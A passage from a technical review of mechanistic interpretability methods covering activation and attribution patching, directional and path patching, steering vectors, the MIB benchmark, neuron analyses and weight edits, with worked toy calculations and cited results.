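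A patch can also fail even though the vector contains the relevant information. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced the vector at "Germany" with the same model's vector at "France". In the median case, this changed the answer to the donor country's capital only 55% of the time, possibly because attention had already copied information about Germany to the later position "is" in the layers below the patch. A low value on the map is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

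### Estimating patches from a gradient

A map of 168 runs is cheap, but maps of smaller components are not. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, so patching every head at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one run of each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slope of the metric with respect to every internal value. If $f(a)$ is the metric when the target has the value $a$ and the rest of the input stays the recipient's, the estimate is

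$$f(a_{\text{donor}}) - f(a_{\text{recipient}}) \approx (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{recipient}}).$$

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, so Nanda estimates that compute falls by a factor of about 30,000 in this example.

The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the recipient's value to the donor's. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the real patches for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor for whole residual vectors and for the first MLP. He had expected almost perfect estimates for the residual stream near the last layer, because the logits there are nearly a linear function of it, but the normalisation step broke the approximation.

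A vector with two entries is enough to show why. Let the metric be the second entry minus the first, after dividing the vector by its length:

$$f(h) = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The recipient $(1, 0)$ gives $-1$ and the donor $(0, 1)$ gives $1$, so the true effect of the patch is 2. The gradient at the recipient is $(0, 1)$, so the estimate is $(-1, 1) \cdot (0, 1) = 1$, half the true effect. Making a vector slightly longer or shorter has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient is zero along the recipient's own vector. The patch removes that vector completely, and the estimate leaves out the effect of removing it. For a small change, such as a head adding $(0, 0.1)$, the estimate of 0.1 is close to the true effect of 0.104.

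Whole residual vectors also contain many features, and a gradient doesn't capture their interactions. If the metric is the product of two features that are both 0 in the recipient and 1 in the donor, the gradient and the estimate are both 0, although the real effect is 1. Similarly, an attention weight very close to 0 hardly responds to small changes, even if the full patch would bring it close to 1.

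It may seem surprising that a stream built from additions behaves so non-linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that only the sum is linear. Suppose an experimenter adds $\delta$ at one position after layer $\ell$, and let $c_j$ be what layer $j$ adds at that position, with $c'_j$ its value after the change. The vector after the last layer then changes by

$$\delta + \sum_{j > \ell} \left(c'_j - c_j\right).$$

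Every later layer receives a different input and adds something different, and nothing in the architecture makes these differences proportional to $\delta$.

Nanda suggests treating the length in the normalisation step as a constant, which gives the correct answer of 2 in the two-entry example. He mainly recommends using attribution patching to find candidates and then properly patching the most promising ones. Even the poor estimates for the residual stream gave a rough picture of the real map.

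### Patching one direction

A residual vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, many more than the model needs to record which of two names is the repeated one. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter replaces only the component along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\right) v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for the direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal at the last position, and the name movers in later layers use it to choose which name to copy. A typical recipient begins "Mary and John" and the donor begins "John and Mary". Both continue with John giving something, so both should end in "Mary". If the patch transfers only the position signal, the name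 movers avoid "Mary" and the model answers "John". Recovery cannot be used because the two original answers are the same, so Makelov and colleagues measured how far the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell. A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. They found the directions by distributed alignment search and tested them on names and sentence templates that the search had not used.

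| What they patched at the last position | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All neurons of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
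| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The method succeeds in the first three rows. Changing one direction has a larger effect than changing the whole vector, though the search optimised the direction for this effect. The direction still works without the part that has no effect on the three main name movers. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

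The MLP rows are odd, because copying one direction has a sizeable effect while copying all the neurons, including that direction, has almost none.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain this result with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first also copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Now take $x = 1$ as the recipient and $x = 5$ as the donor, and patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second one:

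$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output matches the donor's, even though the unit that carries the signal still has the recipient's value. The patch takes the difference between the prompts from the first unit and uses it to activate the second.

MLPs allow many such combinations. The MLP in layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. I think this rules out the idea that the search had discovered something the layer learned.

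 A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

The residual stream is less prone to this problem. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through its residual vector, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found no part of the vector after layer 8 that is unused by all later components.

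Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the toy network's third unit, which genuinely carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains and the genuine direction fails the test. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%. If we rescale the remaining part to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, patching along either direction gives 5. Either way, the test does not single out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons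 with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4% of answers a failure to find anything, and warn that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. But the average difference in GPT-2 was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one component among several. Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search therefore only had to find a direction that produces the donor's answer.

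The two groups agree more about how GPT-2 behaves than about whether to call the result an "illusion". When Wu and colleagues searched for the position signal in the residual stream, patching changed 11% of answers at the input of layer 8 and 69% at its output. Patching the MLP's input or output changed about 0%. The MLP direction shows something the network can do, but it would mislead anyone trying to find where the network normally handles name position.

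### Steering vectors with more than one effect

Steering also changes the residual stream along a direction, and researchers often take its success as evidence that the direction represents a concept. This inference relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models represent concepts as directions. In one common version, a larger multiple of a concept's vector represents more of that concept, and the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both together.

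Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

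An MLP could produce such effects with a few neurons. Let $\sigma(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the vector. The combination

$$\sigma(\alpha - 1) - 2\sigma(\alpha - 2) + \sigma(\alpha - 3)$$

is positive only when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 3, so it could turn on a behaviour that disappears at higher strengths. Likewise, a neuron computing $\sigma(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1.5)$ stays silent when either of two vectors is present at strength 1 and becomes active when both are. This is only an illustration of what the architecture permits, but it shows that Hewitt's results need no exotic mechanism.

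An experimenter who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one strength might have called it the direction for negative sentiment. Experimenters therefore need to test a direction at other strengths and in combination with other vectors before they say it represents a concept.

Hewitt's vectors could be called artificial, since he searched for ones with these properties. He replies that averages of internal values are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. This answers the objection that his method is unusual, but the experiments don't show how often vectors found for one purpose behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and argues only against relying on linearity.

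In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors that weren't designed as counterexamples. He compared them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break internal vectors down into a few learned directions, across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a steering vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be among the largest in its breakdown. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance. The mismatch may partly reflect flaws in the autoencoder's features.

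### States the model does not reach by itself

Grant and colleagues' circle example showed how a patch can create a vector that no prompt would produce. They also measured how far altered vectors were from natural ones for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing vectors with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. For all three, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than natural vectors were from each other.

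To show how such a vector can give the expected answer through a dormant pathway, Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three neurons:

$$n_1 = \sigma(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5), \quad n_2 = \sigma(x_2 - 0.5), \quad n_3 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

The network classifies an input as A if the sum of the neurons is positive, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural vectors. The average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the last two rows of the table show the B vectors with this difference added.

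| Vector | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered vectors count as A, so the intervention succeeds every time. But the first succeeds only through $n_3$, which is inactive on every natural vector, and an experimenter could not tell this from the output alone.

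The extra activity can also affect the output when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The first altered vector still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but it gives C between 0.75 and 1, where no natural vector would. Testing an intervention in one context can therefore miss a side effect that appears in another.

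One remedy is to move the altered vector to the nearest average of natural A vectors, but an average of natural vectors is not necessarily natural itself. In the example, this remedy gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the midpoint of the two natural A vectors. This vector no longer activates $n_3$, but its sum is 0, so the network classifies it as B.

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by changing how they search for directions. For each patch, they average natural vectors that have the properties the patched vector should have, then penalise the patched vector's distance from that average. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions found with less divergence also worked better on classes outside the training set. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty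 to the usual training objective reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. However, the method needs labels for the relevant properties, and a patch may still activate a dormant pathway even when the distance is smaller.

Inserting a state that a model did not reach by itself can also be informative. Cheng and colleagues took vectors from one model, rotated and rescaled them, and inserted them into another. This made the second model give the right answer for 18% of the facts that it stored but failed to recall. The result suggests that the facts were in the second model's weights and that its own vector had failed to retrieve them.

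### Explanations that fit an untrained network

Distributed alignment search looks for directions, so it only considers rotations of the residual vector. The theory it is based on, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear maps. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task describes every network that solves it.

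The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal vectors. A flexible enough map can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. It can recover the whole input from the vector, compute the algorithm's answer after the change, and output a vector that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the John and Mary task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. They trained maps to swap this variable between prompts and measured how often the model then gave the answer the algorithm predicts. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the score was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the score in the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task and came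 close to 100% only at the end of training.

The non-linear maps failed on test prompts with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests they had partly memorised the names. Sutter and colleagues therefore want such analyses to give more weight to generalisation. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the model represents the feature linearly, and otherwise a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They admit that they have no principled way to set that trade-off, and that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

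Hewitt's results make it harder to justify linear maps by assuming that models represent concepts linearly. A practical reason to prefer them is still that a linear map can do less of the computation itself than a nonlinear map. Researchers can check how much the map does by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model and by testing on names the search has not used. If the untrained copy scores about as well, the trained model's score is not evidence of what the model learned.

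## Changing attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or weights instead

In the John and Mary sentence, patching the residual stream shows that information about the repeated name reaches the final position in layers 7 and 8. Those layers have 24 attention heads in total, and researchers can find which ones moved the information by patching them one at a time. Smaller targets like these support more specific claims, but their effects are harder to add up because later components respond to a change and several components may do the same job.

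### What a patch to one component changes

A head's output depends on its attention weights (its attention pattern) and on the values it reads. An experimenter can patch the two separately.

Suppose a head reads from two positions. In the recipient, the values are 1 and 5 and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 1.4. In the donor, the values are 2 and 6 and the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the output is 5.6. Patching only the attention weights gives $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 5 = 4.6$, and patching only the values gives 2.4, so most of the difference in the head's output between the two prompts comes from where it attends.

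Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found the opposite for steering vectors that make a model refuse requests. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced performance by only 8.75%. The vectors worked mainly by changing what the attention heads copied rather than where they attended.

An MLP's output at one position is also a sum, with one term per neuron:

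$$W_2 h = \sum_j h_j\, w_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its column of the matrix $W_2$. The column is fixed after training. A neuron therefore always writes along the same line in the residual stream, and the input determines only how much it writes and with which sign. Ablating a neuron removes its term.

### Path patching and compensation

Ordinary patching of a head changes the input to every later component, whereas path patching changes the input to only one. To test the path from component A to a later component B, the experimenter

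1. runs both prompts and saves A's output in each, $o_A$ for the recipient and $o_A'$ for the donor;
2. calculates the input B would receive in the recipient run if only A's term were different, $x_B' = x_B - o_A + o_A'$;
3. runs B on that input and saves the result;
4. runs the recipient again with this result in place of B's output, and lets everything after B recompute.

A's output stays at the recipient's value in the last run, so the change can reach the rest of the model only through B. If B is a head, the experimenter can use $x_B'$ for only B's query, key or value. This separates A's effect on where B attends from its effect on what B copies. To measure A's direct effect, the experimenter treats the final logits as B.

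The extra detail requires many more tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but it has 32,491 connections to test if we include the embedding and the logits and count each head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

A small example with two circuits shows what ordinary ablation can hide. In both circuits, the logit difference is $y = a + b$, where head A writes $a$ and a later component B writes $b$. A normally writes 2, and the experimenter sets this to 0. In the first circuit, B subtracts whatever A wrote, so $b = -a$. In the second, B makes up 70% of any shortfall below 2, so $b = 0.7\,\sigma(2 - a)$, where $\sigma$ again turns negative numbers into 0.

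| Circuit | Change in $y$, ordinary ablation | Direct path only | Path through B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B subtracts A's output | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| B makes up a shortfall | −0.6 | −2 | +1.4 |

In the first circuit, ordinary ablation of A shows no effect, although A has a large effect along each path. In the second, ablation understates A's contribution, as it does for the name movers in GPT-2 small, whose backups compensate for their loss. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

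In both circuits, $b$ rises when $a$ falls, so an experimenter who sees B's output rise after an ablation can't conclude that B is a backup. B may be a suppressor that now has less to suppress. B's output in the unmodified run distinguishes the two circuits, since it is $-2$ in the first and 0 in the second.

Normalisation can also compensate for an ablation, even if no other component changes its output. If the final vector is $(4, 3)$, dividing it by its length gives $(0.8, 0.6)$. If one head contributed $(2, 1.5)$ of that vector, ablating the head leaves $(2, 1.5)$, which also normalises to $(0.8, 0.6)$.

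The number to report depends on the claim. The direct effect of $-2$ measures what A contributes in the intact model, while the total effect of $-0.6$ measures how removing A changes the model's performance. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by removing a head needs the total effect.

### Comparing targets on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models and tasks. The main tasks are the John and Mary sentences, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every method runs on every model.

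The first of its two tracks tests how well a method finds a circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter for a task. The evaluation patches everything outside the circuit with values from a second prompt and calculates

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. They then take the area between the resulting curve and 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

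| How the method ranks parts of the model | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients at several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with gradients at several points | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

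Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole heads and MLPs. This is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so circuits made of whole components reach a given size sooner. But connections also have a real advantage, because if a head helps along one path and hurts along another, the circuit can include only the helpful path.

More surprisingly, the estimates sometimes beat the exact measurement. On the Qwen tasks, patching each connection did far worse than estimating the patches from a gradient. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. In that model, exact patching ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 71% or 81% for the two methods that take gradients at several points. They suggest that exact patching did worse because it takes so much compute that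 they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. The gradient methods have this weakness too, so it cannot by itself explain why they did better.

The second track tests whether a method can find one variable inside a vector. In the colour task, the variable might be the right option's position in the list. If the right option is second in the donor prompt's list, and that prompt uses different letters from the recipient's, patching only the position should make the model choose the recipient's second letter. Patching the answer itself should make it choose the donor's letter.

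Replacing the whole residual vector in Gemma-2 gave the answer predicted for the position variable 44% of the time on average over layers, and 77% at the best layer. Directions from distributed alignment search raised these figures to 77% and 93%. For the answer letter, replacing the whole vector scored 100% at the best layer. Replacing the whole vector therefore works well for locating an answer but poorly for separating two variables at the same place. No method did well on the carried digit in addition, with results at chance for Gemma-2 and at best 65% for Llama.

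The baselines in this track used head outputs only for the John and Mary sentences, where the variables were the repeated name and its position. The targets were four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. The best assignment of whole heads matched three to position and one to the name. Using directions within the heads' outputs instead reduced the squared error in predicting the logits from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Mueller and colleagues did not test any variable in both the residual stream and the heads, so their results don't show which is the better target.

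Later entries improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best gains in the circuit track came from combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. In the second track, methods with non-linear parts also made substantial gains. Given Sutter and colleagues' result on non-linear maps, those gains need to be compared with results from an untrained model before they count as evidence about what the trained model represents.

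### Choosing heads by their effect on a long response

In most of these tests the answer is a single token. A refusal or a poem is spread over many tokens, and no single logit measures it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score each head on complete responses instead. They take two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and the same prompt with "verse", and save the model's response to each. They then patch one head's output from the verse prompt into the prose prompt and calculate

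$$\log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, \text{patch}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, \text{patch}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model produces the whole response $r$ after the prompt $p$. Because both responses are fixed in advance, this is a form of teacher forcing. It measures how far a head shifts the model towards an existing poem, and a separate steering experiment has to test whether the model then writes a new one.

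Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran that experiment on three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and switching from prose to verse. They steered the top-ranked heads using three methods and ten strengths, and tried twelve values for the proportion of heads steered. Another model graded the responses for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency, and only those with top marks on all three counted as successes.

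| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear classifiers trained on each head's output | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Setting each head to zero | 26% |

The averages are low because they include settings too weak to work or strong enough to ruin the text. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal in the smallest model. The ranking also varied. For verse in Qwen, when each head's output was overwritten with an average, the classifiers reached 45% and activation patching only 20%.

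Choosing heads by setting them to zero worked no better than choosing them at random. This may be because other heads compensate for the zeroed ones, or because a head needed for writing prose can't necessarily introduce verse.

Two further results limit what we can conclude from the selected heads. On sycophancy, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. In Qwen, adding the unscaled steering vectors to all heads succeeded 94% of the time for refusal, 100% for sycophancy and 94% for verse. At twice that strength, the success rate for refusal fell to 6%, so steering all heads requires a more careful choice of strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect that selecting heads will matter more for finer goals, such as controlling several concepts together, but they did not test this. Success rates also fell on new datasets, to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and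 20–80% for verse.

### Single neurons

Researchers had largely moved from neurons to learned features because many neurons activate on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsider these objections by examining what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it.

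One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward the token "John". It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of a Gospel. Someone who looked only at its inputs would see two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap tested such readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A moved vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, whereas its meaning should have changed if each layer used its own code. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but it could still contribute different concepts on different prompts.

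The third objection still partly holds. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This would happen even without compensation if the neurons' effects simply added up. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and 30 neurons each add 0.2 to that lead, ablating one leaves a lead of 2.8, and accuracy doesn't change until the 15th ablation removes the lead.

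Groups of neurons are more practical targets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested how many neurons matter at one time. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, and the 92.2% refers to neurons in those blocks.

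That share depends heavily on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which has no such selection of blocks, had to keep 37.9% of its neurons per token, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single prediction has to include more neurons in a larger model.

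### A weight edit that works as steering

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because it adds a fixed vector in an amount that depends on the input. The same description fits some changes to a model's weights. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods.

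A patch usually lasts for one run, whereas a weight edit applies at every position of every prompt until someone reverses it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradients. The small model often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

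Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one version of each reasoning productively and the other looping. It averaged the residual vectors over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the loop direction $u$. In the MLPs of layers 15 and 19, it then changed selected columns of the output matrix, here called $W$:

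$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the column that points along $u$. Astra used $\alpha = 6$, which reverses that part and makes it five times as large. Every column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the whole change to the matrix has rank one, meaning that a single pair of vectors describes it:

$$\Delta W = u v^{\top}, \qquad v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j),$$

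with $v_j = 0$ for columns that Astra left alone. The edited MLP then outputs

$$(W + u v^{\top})\,h = W h + (v \cdot h)\,u .$$

The last term is a steering vector $u$ with strength $v \cdot h$. For example, suppose $u = (1, 0)$ and two neurons have the columns $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. With $\alpha = 6$, the first column becomes $(-10, 1)$ and the second stays the same, so $v = (-12, 0)$. If the activations are $h = (0.5, 1)$, the MLP's output changes from $(1, 3.5)$ to $(-5, 3.5)$, a step of $-6$ along $u$. If the first neuron is inactive, the edit doesn't change the output.

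Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, found the same equivalence and objected to calling the edit a new kind of programming. In their view, Astra combined a known steering technique with a clever choice of synthetic texts, which gave a better direction than the small model's own output did. They improved the edit further by training the vector that sets its strength.

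Any edit to an MLP's output matrix amounts to input-dependent steering along one or more directions, because any change to a matrix is a sum of rank-one changes. Astra's edit is unusual in needing only one direction. The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of columns. On training problems, editing every column along the chosen direction with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for $v$ with a standard optimisation that changed only 8 columns per layer instead of 64, and accuracy on MATH-500 was about the same, at 51.7% compared with 50.9%.

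If $v \cdot h$ is nearly the same for every token, the edit becomes ordinary steering with a constant vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found such a case in the same Qwen model by training only the weights with the largest gradients. These weights were concentrated on the most nearly constant channel (one entry of an internal vector) in each of the first three layers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edits raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched an edit confined to those channels. With a longer limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction and 62.2% when combined with one of the trained edits at half strength, so one behaviour can have several good places to edit.

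### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a mechanism

Earlier work on facts had led to a similar conclusion. Researchers had traced facts by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, restoring the original internal values one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited MLP weights at the layers with the largest effect, and took the success of the edits as support for the tracing. Hase and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with editing success in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. They point out that a successful edit at the suggested layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary or the best choice, or that stronger tracing effects go with better edits.

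This can happen because tracing measures where restoring the model's own information brings back the answer, while editing depends on where a new vector can override that information. Many layers may allow such an override if later layers read the same residual stream. Results for long responses are similar. The heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues selected were better targets than random heads when they steered only a few, but steering all heads could work as well.

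*Causal Abstraction* argues more generally that if patching a variable between prompts changes the output as predicted, the experimenter can use that variable to control the model. It adds that the converse fails, because steering can act on a vector that has the same value for every input. Patching such a vector from another prompt replaces it with an identical one, so it never has an effect. Similarly, the values of the channels that Syed found hardly vary, so patching them between ordinary prompts should do very little, even though edits concentrated on them more than doubled the model's accuracy.

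## What earlier tokens store in the attention cache and how the answer depends on it

By the time a model answers a question about a long prompt, most of its computation is done and the results are in the KV cache. The model may have stored the prompt's facts separately and combine them only when it answers, or it may have combined them earlier and stored the result. In the second case, patching the token that states a fact may not change the answer, because the combined result is already in the cache.

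### Preparation and by-products

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why it would compute anything at one position that only helps at a later one. The reason is that the training signal also flows backwards through attention. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the prediction loss at position $j$, the gradient is

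$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the immediate prediction, while those with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ that helps prediction at a later position.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used these terms to separate two explanations for why earlier positions hold useful information. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes information at a position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later. To test these hypotheses, they trained models without the terms for $j > i$, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training does not adjust what those positions compute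 to improve later predictions.

On an artificial task, earlier positions had to prepare for later ones. The model received random numbers $x_n$ and sometimes had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and the last position adds them up in the second. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

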